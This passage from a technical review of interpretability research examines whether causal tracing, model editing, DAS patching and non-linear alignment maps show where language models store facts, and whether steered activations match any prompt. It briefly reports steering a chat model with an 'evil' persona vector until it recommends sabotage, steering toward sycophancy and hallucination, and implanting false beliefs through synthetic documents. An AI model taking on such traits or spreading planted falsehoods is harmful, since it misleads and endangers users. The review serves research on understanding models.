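Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in ROME's success one can predict from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, and from both together:

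| Measure of success | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer on the edited prompt | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| New answer on rephrased prompts | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Similar subjects unaffected | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Average of the three scores | 62.0% | 0.3% | 62.9% |

The first row is less informative than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score exceeded 96% at every tested layer except the last. Nearly all the variation between layers comes from that one layer, so tracing had little left to predict. Scores on rephrased prompts varied more across layers, and tracing added 2.4 points there, which is still little help in choosing a layer.

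Facts may be spread across every layer. To check this, the researchers looked at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added only 0.2 points. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer on the noisy prompts used for tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

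Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where a model carries information, while an edit in one layer may override what several other layers contribute. This fits the conjecture that any middle layer could store a fact. But if any of them could, a successful edit in one layer is not evidence that the model originally stored the fact there.

Later work mostly agrees that tracing scores predict edit success poorly. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact about the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites further evidence against relying on tracing scores and proposes using gradients to choose layers instead. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), however, found that edits worked better at layers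 and word positions with larger tracing effects.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, but the best layers did not match exactly, so the researchers chose which layers to edit by trying edits. Tracing may be a reasonable guide to the general region but a poor guide to the best layer for a particular fact.

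### Turning a patch into an edit

Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism for these results. Suppose we patch one direction v of an MLP layer from prompt B into prompt A, where the activations are x_B and x_A. The layer's output changes by

((x_B − x_A)·v) W_out v

A rank-one edit changes the layer's output for x_A by

(b·x_A) a

The two changes are identical if a = ((x_B − x_A)·v) W_out v and b·x_A = 1. So for every one-direction patch in an MLP layer, there is a rank-one edit that makes the same change to the layer's output at that token.

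In the earlier three-unit network, input 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). Patching the mixture of units 1 and 2 from input 5 raised the output for input 1 by 4, so a = 4. One permitted choice of b is (1, 0, 0), which changes the output weights to (4, 2, 1). Input 1 now gives 4·1 + 2·0 + 1·1 = 5, the same output as with the patch.

This edit works by connecting unit 1 to the output, and it leaves the weight of unit 3 as it was. Someone who took the successful edit as evidence that unit 1 had carried the signal would be wrong. (The edit also turns every other input x into 5x, because all the hidden states lie on one line. In a language model, different subjects produce activations in different directions, so b can respond strongly to one subject and weakly to others.)

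Most MLP layers between communicating components should contain combinations of disconnected and dormant directions, so rank-one edits that exploit these combinations should exist there too. Unlike a patch, an edit is permanent and applies at every token. Still, when the researchers replaced patches with the corresponding edits in GPT-2 XL, the model's predictions hardly differed.

### Patching facts in GPT-2 XL

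Makelov and colleagues ran the patching experiment on 40 pairs of facts covering eight relations. In a pair such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they patched from the last token of one subject into the last token of the other. They used DAS to train a separate direction for each pair, aiming in this example to change "Paris" to "Rome".

The results were similar to those for name order but more clear-cut. The trained directions often changed the answer, while patching the whole MLP activation or only the row-space part of the direction had almost no effect. The null-space part closely resembled the difference between the two subjects' activations.

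The researchers then did the reverse, starting from ROME edits and looking for activation interventions that imitate them. Ordinary patches could not make large enough changes because they require v to have length 1. The researchers therefore allowed v to have any length and replaced each activation x with x − (v·x)v. This changes the layer's output by −(v·x)W_out v. To match ROME, W_out v must point along a, which determines the row-space part of v except for its scale. W_out discards the null-space part, so they could choose it to make the intervention respond to the same activations as the edit.

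In layers 20 to 35, the imitation closely matched ROME in its rewrite scores, the direction it responded to, and how much it changed the model overall. Without the null-space part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. The remaining part could still write along a, but it no longer responded to the subject in the way that had made the edit work.

An edit is supposed to change the model, so Makelov and colleagues do not call the edit itself an illusion. The mistake is inferring from its success that the layer stored the fact. Their algebra shows that an edit can open a new route, not that every edit does. The same formula would also succeed in a layer that stores the fact, so success alone doesn't show whether the layer stored it.

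### Does the patch only return an answer?

Wu and colleagues object that this misuses DAS. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it probably overfits and would not work on other pairs. The direction also matches the network only to a trivial algorithm, "return the answer from the other prompt". They expect many directions to pass such a test in any model that gives the right answers, and they consider such results meaningless as explanations.

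This is a good reason not to treat the 40 pairs as evidence of how GPT-2 XL represents locations, but it weakens the result about editing much less. ROME also fits its value y to one fact, by design. If directions that merely return an answer are easy to find, edits that merely return an answer should be easy to find too, which is why their success is such weak evidence about storage. The measurements by Hase and colleagues don't involve DAS, and the algebra holds for any direction, however it was found.

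ROME's success on rephrased prompts only partly addresses the objection that it overfits. In GPT-style models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so words after "Space Needle" cannot change the activation at the end of the name. The edited layer therefore adds the same vector whichever question follows. The test shows that later layers can turn this vector into "Paris" for several wordings, but not that the edit changed the model's knowledge of the building.

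Training on many examples and testing on new ones, as Wu and colleagues recommend, might not solve the problem either. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make Alpaca-7B, a chat model, more truthful. They trained on 60% of the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark and kept the rest for validation and testing. Following earlier work, they selected the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones.

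When they steered these heads with differences of averages, the selected heads clearly outperformed random ones. They then trained rank-one weight updates, which by the same algebra add a fixed vector at a strength that depends on the activation. With these optimized edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning that was not restricted to particular heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were as effective on their own, though none was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The selected heads therefore had a clear advantage only when the intervention was far from the best available.

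### Whether edits reach related facts

An edit that only makes the model return a new answer should fail on questions that ask about the fact from another direction. Meng and colleagues noted that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

RippleEdits, a benchmark by Roi Cohen and colleagues, tests whether an edited model correctly answers questions about the consequences of the edit. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates it with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then give the new person's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, and name the new person when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.

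*SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits with three methods that also edit MLP weights:

| Type of question | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences of the edit | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Facts about the new answer | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Subject described but not named | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some other scores in the same results are exactly 100%, so a few categories may contain very few questions, and the zeros may be less meaningful than they look. The zeros would still be expected if the edit responds to the activation at the end of Prince's name, because a question that never mentions Prince might not produce that activation. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization, the first row, the hardest category.

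In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more distant consequences in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They checked whether the model used this when it wrote code for a smart oven, answered questions about bakery safety, or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. Edits made with AlphaEdit generally failed to carry over to such tasks.

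Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, often succeeded, but it was less reliable for claims that contradict basic science. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because Slocum and colleagues had to break a detailed story into many one-sentence edits. But it shows that the same model can connect a false fact to its consequences when it learns the fact through fine-tuning.

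*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits a fact together with the other facts that must change along a chain of reasoning. Its method scored 9.4% higher than the best competing method on 200 test cases with Llama 3 8B, and 15.8% higher on four-step chains. All the methods compared received the related facts in advance, so the gain is not evidence that editing one fact also updates the others.

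## Matching an algorithm to networks that cannot carry it out

The trained interventions in the last two sections were linear. DAS rotates an activation before swapping part of it, and ROME adds a rank-one matrix. But the theory behind DAS doesn't require a rotation, and a model might store information in a form that no rotation can isolate. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with more flexible functions and could then match an algorithm almost perfectly to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

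### What causal abstraction requires

In this literature, an algorithm is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two agree. That is, changing an activation and running the rest of the network must give the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running the rest of it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this relation as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

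The alignment map is a reversible function that turns a layer's activation into an equally long list of new coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to each variable and leaves the others unassigned. To patch a variable, the researcher copies its coordinates from the source and converts the result back into an activation. DAS does the same with a rotation as the map, but the definition allows any reversible function, however complicated.

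### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect alignment map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text, because every prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. This is almost surely true of transformers with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues also prove.
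- From every layer, the rest of the network can give every possible answer if it receives the right activation. Some language models may be unable to rank certain tokens first, but this seems to be rare in practice.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
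- The network solves the task.

The AND network from the beginning of the report is small enough to show why the theorem holds. It computes two hidden numbers from its inputs x₁ and x₂ and answers "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. An unusual algorithm for the same task first checks whether the two inputs are equal. If they are, it answers with x₁, and otherwise it answers "false". Patching the equality variable from the input (0, 0) into (1, 0) changes its value from "unequal" to "equal", so the algorithm answers with x₁, which is 1 ("true").

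No rotation can reproduce this in the network. Whichever single direction we patch from (0, 0) into (1, 0), the hidden numbers sum to at most 1.35. But an arbitrary reversible function can do it. Suppose it converts the four natural activations as follows:

| Input | Hidden numbers | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | (3, 3) |
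| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | (4, 4) |

We assign the first new coordinate to the equality variable and leave the second unassigned. Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so the first determines whether the two inputs are equal, but only in the sense that we could look up the answer once we know the input.

Patching from (0, 0) into (1, 0) now gives the coordinates (1, 3). No input produces this pair, because the two numbers are always equal on natural inputs, so we can choose which activation it converts back into. The 1 identifies the source and the 3 identifies the base, so we know the algorithm would answer "true" and can pick an unused activation whose sum exceeds 1.8, such as h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0.5. We do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs. The remaining four patches use the same input as base and source, so they change nothing, and the network answers correctly because it solves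 the task. IIA is therefore 100% on all 16 pairs.

The general proof does this layer by layer for every possible input. Unused activations never run out, because the inputs are countable while each answer has uncountably many activations that lead to it. The proof also doesn't require the map to be smooth, so the map may send two nearly identical activations to completely different places.

In this example, we tested the inputs for equality ourselves when we filled in the table. The network contributed four distinguishable activations and a rule for turning activations into answers. The fifth assumption matters only when the base and source are the same input, which is 4 of 16 pairs here. With 1,000 possible inputs, only 1,000 of the million pairs use the same input twice, so the same kind of table would give an IIA of 99.9% for a network that gets every ordinary input wrong.

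### Maps that researchers can train

A lookup table for every possible prompt is impractical, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds such maps. They compared three kinds. The identity map leaves the activation unchanged, so each variable has to occupy a set of individual units. The linear map is the rotation used in DAS. The third is a reversible network, in which each layer makes a change that can be undone exactly, such as adding a learned function of one half of the vector to the other half. More layers make this map more powerful.

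The first experiments used the equality task for two pairs of objects from Geiger and colleagues' work on DAS, with a network of three 16-unit layers. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both equalities fitted the trained network well in the early layers and much worse in the third. A researcher might take this as evidence about where the network stores the two equalities. But with a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, and the difference between layers disappeared. On networks with random weights, the most powerful map still reached an IIA above 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

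In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to store the variables of one algorithm in their second layer, and others to store those of a second algorithm, so the correct match was known. Both algorithms solve a task involving three pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if the middle pair match and at least one outer pair match too. The first algorithm checks the middle pair together with each outer pair and accepts either combination. The second checks the middle pair once, checks separately whether either outer pair match, and requires both.

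With linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect for the algorithm a network had learned, but only about 75% or 65% for the other, depending on the network. With reversible networks as maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both kinds of network. So even where the correct algorithm was known, the extra power removed the difference that the researchers were trying to measure.

### Language models that never learned the task

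The largest experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many points in training. The task was a version of the name task studied in GPT-2 small. The hypothesized algorithm uses one variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. The algorithm then picks the other name. The researchers swapped half of the new coordinates in the middle layer.

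Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. When the map was a reversible network, all four sizes gave near-perfect IIA with random weights. The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models scored lower than their random versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that activations in small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make inputs harder for the map to distinguish. If so, IIA here depended more on how distinguishable the inputs were than on anything the model had learned about names.

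They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training started. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. Linear maps approached it only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

This last result is good evidence for preferring linear maps, since their success depended on what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that IIA with linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may perform part of the computation.

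The researchers repeated the experiment with five other training runs of the 410-million-parameter model. One model failed to learn the task, and for another, even a powerful map found no match. The researchers think they probably trained that map poorly.

### Where the computation happens

In the equality experiment, a patched run passes through ten layers of the alignment map before the swap and ten more after it, while the network itself has only three layers. The map changes the coordinates of the activations, and if nothing is swapped, the two passes cancel exactly and the network behaves as usual. When the swap combines coordinates from two different inputs, the passes no longer cancel, and the ten layers after the swap can compute something new from the mixture.

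Training rewards the map for learning the task itself, because it adjusts the map until patched runs give the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 1.28 million patched examples, more than the 1.05 million ordinary examples they had used to train the network. With the smallest random Pythia model, the map's error stayed flat for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly. Networks sometimes show this pattern when they learn a new skill, so the map may have been learning the task, although the error curve alone can't prove it.

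A random network must still keep different inputs distinguishable, and its layers after the intervention must be able to produce either answer. Most networks meet both conditions whether or not they have learned anything. A near-perfect score with a powerful map on a random network is therefore a clear example of the intervention supplying the computation itself.

### An older argument about probes

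Researchers had argued about a similar problem with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. A powerful probe can succeed by learning the property itself, even if the model doesn't use it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on random labels is good at memorizing, so its accuracy on the real property is weaker evidence about the model. They recommended looking at the difference between the two accuracies.

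Like a probe, a trained alignment map is a learned function that can memorize. Interventions seemed to avoid this problem because, unlike probes, they test whether changing an activation changes the model's behavior. Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts had already applied control tasks to trained interventions in *CausalGym* (2024). By the reasoning behind the theorem, an unrestricted map could score about as well on an arbitrary control as on the real task, so the difference between the two scores would be close to zero.

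A related check keeps the task and randomizes the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. (The title alludes to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish.) One applies the same interpretability method to many randomized networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

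If none of 99 random networks scores as well as the trained one, p is 1/100. For Pythia with an eight-layer map, random networks score about as well as the trained one, so p would be large and the trained model's near-perfect IIA would be weak evidence that it carries out the algorithm. Linear maps should do much better on this test.

Passing the test would show that training made a difference, but not that the network uses the proposed algorithm. In the task with three pairs of objects, random networks often exceeded 80% with a reversible map, while trained networks came close to 100% for both the right algorithm and the wrong one, so both algorithms could pass. Comparing the hypothesis with rival algorithms on the same network would expose this problem.

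### Limiting the map

The simplest defense is to allow only linear maps, which takes away the freedom that the proof relies on. But researchers may then miss information stored in other ways. For example, some small recurrent networks store a sequence of symbols by giving each position a different order of magnitude, and no rotation separates the positions. However, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody had yet found a variable of this kind in a pretrained large language model. Even linear maps can give misleading results, as the trained direction in GPT-2 small's layer-8 MLP showed.

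Ranking methods by IIA alone rewards those with more expressive maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that a non-linear extension of DAS performed best in a competition to locate variables inside language models, but warns about how expressive such non-linear maps are. A position paper, *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the choice of maps "essentially unconstrained" and proposes using linguistic theory to restrict it. This might help with grammar, where linguists have detailed theories of the variables involved, but many other tasks have no comparable theory.

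Researchers could also report how IIA changes as the map becomes more powerful, as some did for probes. A match found with a rotation would then count for more than one that needs a map with eight layers. But this gives no rule for how powerful a map to allow, and Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate about probes never settled that question. They recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps when researchers have reason to think the relevant information is linear.

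### Can anyone learn the map?

The theorem says that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. One of the algorithms in the equality experiment shows the difference. It copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in a single step. IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect one should exist. (Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this task, because the objects are vectors of real numbers and therefore not countable.)

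The activations probably contained the necessary information, since Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activation among 1.28 million. But the reversible network could not get above 55% even on its own training examples. It reached 99% on them when the training set was cut to 1,000 examples. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the reversible network was probably too small to fit the complicated function that the proof describes.

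This is limited reassurance, because a larger map might have succeeded, and in the name task the trained maps were powerful enough to match the algorithm to random models. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the necessary maps even with reversible networks. That is consistent with the result for the algorithm that copies the first object, but not with the near-perfect scores on the name task.

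### Testing on unseen inputs

The main name experiment used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names as well, even the powerful map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it was still perfect, and the linear map still did reasonably well. In a random model, names are probably arbitrary patterns, so a map trained on some of them would not work on new ones. A trained model may represent the order of the names in much the same way whichever names appear.

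Testing on new examples is the best defense in the experiments, but it detects only a map that has memorized its training data, not one that has learned to do the task. In the equality task, the researchers sampled objects at random from a continuous range, so almost all the test objects should have been new, yet the map still exceeded 80% on a random network. Equality is a general rule that the map can learn, as long as the network preserves enough information about the objects.

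Geiger, Harding and Icard also focus their reply on generalization. They accept the theorem and connect it to an older philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Others answered that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. The theorem is a stronger version of the old argument because the matched network responds correctly to the specified interventions.

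Geiger and colleagues nevertheless keep the permissive definition of implementing an algorithm. On their view, a claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true and still explain very little. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with untested inputs or after further training. They give the example of a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child really uses a general rule for sameness, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. An algorithm that matches a network only through a contrived translation gives no reason to expect the network to handle new cases in this way.

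The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because neither treats a high IIA from an unrestricted map as evidence of how a network normally works. Sutter and colleagues call causal abstraction vacuous without assumptions about how networks encode information. Geiger and colleagues think the bare definition is worth keeping, but agree that explanation requires more restrictive maps and that the right restrictions may differ between networks and tasks.

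*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs by how they behave under patching and finds groups on which a proposed algorithm fits almost perfectly, instead of reporting one average IIA. This could reveal that an algorithm works only for certain inputs, but a powerful enough map could still make the algorithm appear to fit every group.

A restricted map can also fail, which makes its successes more informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS that learns how many rotated coordinates to swap. In two versions of a model, the swaps were meant to exchange the carry between paired four-digit arithmetic problems. After training on 1,024 pairs, they gave the predicted answer on 1.6% of 64 new pairs for one version and 12.5% for the other. These swaps did not isolate the carry, though the model may still represent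 it in some other form or place.

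## Steered states that no prompt reproduces

The lookup table for the AND network in the last section worked by sending patched runs to activations that no input produces. Ordinary steering also reaches such activations. Mishra and colleagues prove this for several kinds of steering vector and conclude that steered behavior "is not exhibited by any real prompt". But their theorems cover only exact activations, and a prompt can produce the same behavior from a different activation.

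Persona vectors, which push a chat model toward a character trait, show the difference. Chen, Arditi and colleagues compute each vector as the difference between the model's average activations under instructions that ask for the trait and under instructions that ask for its opposite. Mishra and colleagues used a vector for the trait "evil" on Llama 3.2 1B and asked the model how someone could get ahead quickly in a career. Without the vector, it suggested setting clear goals and building a network. With it, the model advised against wasting time on "mediocre people" and recommended sabotage.

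### Different prompts give different activations

The theorems build on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at their last token. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the model's random initial weights. Sutter and colleagues had proved a similar result for untrained models, and the newer proof also covers trained models.

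For two prompts s and s′, let h be the squared distance between their last-token activations, as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Standard transformers are real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes them around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. So if one choice of weights separates the two prompts, almost all choices do. Such weights are easy to find. For example, if the prompts end in different tokens, we can switch off every layer and give those tokens different starting vectors. Training almost surely preserves the separation, because a gradient descent step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it onto a set with no volume.

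Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same last-token activation in any of six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

If an activation identifies its prompt, an algorithm can recover the text from the activations. SipIt does this one token at a time. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one gives the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 small's activations, taking about 28 seconds per 20-token prompt.

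### Three kinds of steering vector

Steering at a single layer changes the natural activation r to r + λv, where v is the steering vector and λ its strength. This equals another prompt's activation r′ only if λv = r′ − r. Prompts are countable, so only countably many vectors satisfy this condition, and a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of them. Mishra and colleagues prove a more general version using the same method as for h(θ). They show that the squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's natural activation is not identically zero.

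But researchers usually compute steering vectors from the model, often as the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts. This difference depends on the same weights as the activations it shifts, so a steered activation could in principle match one that a prompt produces. The difference is also a real-analytic function of the weights, however, so finding one choice of weights without a match is again enough. To find one, Mishra and colleagues switch off layers until the activations are simple enough to calculate by hand. In one case, a match would then require all the prompts in one group to have the same length and all those in the other group to have a different length. They assume this is not the case.

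They also require at least two prompts in each group. With only one in each, v would be r(x) − r(y), and adding it to the activation for prompt y would give exactly the activation for prompt x.

The proof also assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a group. Chat prompts violate this assumption as written, because they all begin with the same template markers. This looks fixable, since markers that both groups share cancel in the subtraction, at least in the simpler steps of the proof.

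By the third theorem, a vector chosen to produce a match at one position almost surely fails to produce one at the next token, because it would also have to equal the difference between the two prompts' activations there.

This theorem depends on adding the same vector at every token. If the vector can change from token to token, steering can match a prompt exactly. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) describe the effect of an added instruction as a vector at each token of the reply, equal to the activation with the instruction minus the activation without it. Adding these vectors to the activations without the instruction therefore reproduces the prompted state.

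These gaps in what prompts can reach exist because text is discrete. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that GPT-style transformers can almost always produce any final activations if the input vectors can be chosen freely, not just from the fixed list of token vectors. Each layer normalizes its input before processing it, so the amount f(x) that it adds to an input x is bounded. To get an output y, we need an x with x = y − f(x). Because f(x) is bounded, the right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution. Jiang and Haghtalab note that their result does not carry over directly to text prompts.

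### Turning steered activations back into text

Mishra and colleagues tested their claim on three small chat models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. For the persona vector, they used ten questions, which SipIt recovered from natural activations in all three models. SipIt failed to find a match for even the first token of any question in any model when the activations were steered.

They then made SipIt accept the nearest token at each position. This usually rebuilt the original question exactly, and otherwise changed only a few tokens. The models answered the rebuilt questions normally, without the evil persona. The original question remained nearest even when the researchers increased the steering strength. They took this as a sign that steering causes unnatural shifts that no other prompt can reproduce.

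Geometry offers a simpler explanation. Let D be the difference between the natural activation for some other token and the one for the original token. The steered activation is closer to the other token only if

2λ(v·D) > ‖D‖²

If D is perpendicular to v, the left side is zero, and the original token stays closer no matter how strong the steering is. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a vector for a character trait is probably close to perpendicular to the differences between most pairs of tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still recovers the original prompt when the steering is weak enough that each shift is less than half the smallest gap between the activations of different tokens.

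We learn little about how steering works from recovering the original question, because a vector with no visible effect on the replies would probably give the same result, including the inexact match. Mishra and colleagues report no control with such a vector.

SipIt also considers only prompts of the same length as the original, whereas people usually prompt a persona by adding an instruction. In a test with their other steering vector, Mishra and colleagues relaxed this restriction by placing 1 to 64 example exchanges before the question. In Llama, the activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. The distance increased only slightly in the other models.

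But examples can partly imitate steering and still increase the distance to the steered activation, because their content also moves the activations in other ways. Suppose a steering vector shifts an activation by 4 units, and the examples shift it by 3 units in the same direction and 6 units in a perpendicular one. The examples reproduce three quarters of the steering shift, but the distance to the steered activation increases from 4 to √(1² + 6²), or about 6.1.

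### Harmless changes are unreachable too

If we move a natural activation by a billionth of its length in a random direction, almost surely no prompt produces the resulting activation, but the model's reply would almost certainly be the same. So we can't use the fact that no prompt produces a steered state to tell whether the steering vector works through a hidden pathway or does nothing.

If reproducing a behavior required an exact match, one prompt could not reproduce the behavior that another produces either. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the capital of France" almost surely give different last-token activations, even if the model answers "Paris" to both. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends this result to next-token probabilities, which almost surely differ too, if only slightly.

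With persona vectors, we already know that prompts can bring out the trait, because researchers compute the vectors from prompts that do. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the two approaches on three traits: evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and hallucination (making things up). They set the steering strength so that steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones, and a language model scored how strongly the replies showed each trait:

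| Average trait score | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of averages, added at one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |

In this report's terms, these steered activations are unreachable, but their effects are not unmatched, because ordinary prompts brought out the traits more strongly than the standard vectors did.

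The theorems also treat activations as real numbers, while computers store them with limited precision. At 16 bits per number, the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 small activation have at most 2^12,288 possible combinations of values. The model accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 2^15,992 prompts, so some prompts must share a last-token activation.

The argument from probability zero no longer applies as it stands. Steering may still be unlikely to produce an activation that a prompt also produces, and matching a whole sequence of activations would be much harder than matching one. Mishra and colleagues leave quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, to future work, though they got similar results with a 4-bit version of Llama. Nikolaou and colleagues found no shared activations among the prompts they compared in quantized models.

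### How close steering comes to a prompt

The theorems don't determine how close steered activations come to those of prompts that ask for a trait, but Heyman and Vandeputte measured this. They divided the distance between the steered and prompted activations by the size of the shift that the prompt causes. The resulting score is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an unsteered model. For example, if the prompt shifts an activation by (4, 0) and steering shifts it by (4, 5), the distance between them is 5 and the score is 1.25. Steering reproduces the prompt's full effect in the first coordinate, but the extra change in the second makes the overall match worse than no steering.

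In Llama 3.2 3B, steering toward sycophancy at one layer gave scores above 1 at that layer, but the scores fell below 1 in later layers. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model partly recovers from the unusual state. This is some evidence that steering and prompting lead to similar later computation, though a score below 1 can still be far from a match.

Some of the mismatch comes from adding the same vector with the same strength at every token. Instructions shift the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. To reproduce the prompted activations, Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a method that steers at every layer and sets its strength separately for each token.

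For comparison, the study measured how far apart the activations were under differently worded instructions for the same trait. From layer 10 onward, the trained steering came closer to the prompted activations than the reworded instructions did, but a test that requires an exact match would count both as failures.

### Searching for text that matches a steered state

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, searched for text that reproduces steered activations. One experiment used a vector that makes models answer in German, computed from German and English versions of the same instructions and answers. Akar added it at four layers, but only at the template tokens between the user's prompt and the reply. Akar then ran an automated search for 20 tokens to append to the prompt that would bring the activations at the same layers and template tokens as close as possible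 to the steered ones.

The distance fell quickly at first, then leveled off after about 100 steps without reaching zero. The replies matched much better than the activations. Gemma 2 2B answered 90% of 30 English prompts in German with the vector and 86.7% with the added text. Three other models reached 96.7% or 100% with the added text.

German is an easy target, since simply asking for an answer in German would probably work too. But matching activations did help the search. When Akar aimed the search at a fixed German opening sentence instead, Gemma answered in German only 36.7% of the time.

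Akar also measured how the added text shifted Gemma's activations, averaged the shift over the 30 prompts, and used the average as a steering vector. When doubled in size, this vector produced German replies to 80% of the prompts. This is only weak evidence that the text and the original vector work in similar ways, because any text that makes a model answer in German might shift its activations in a direction that works for steering.

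Akar required a match at only a few tokens, which is much easier than matching a whole prompt. In another version, the search placed text before the prompt, where the text could also affect the activations at the prompt's own tokens. Gemma answered in German 60% of the time when the search matched only the template tokens, and 33.3% of the time when it also had to match the prompt tokens.

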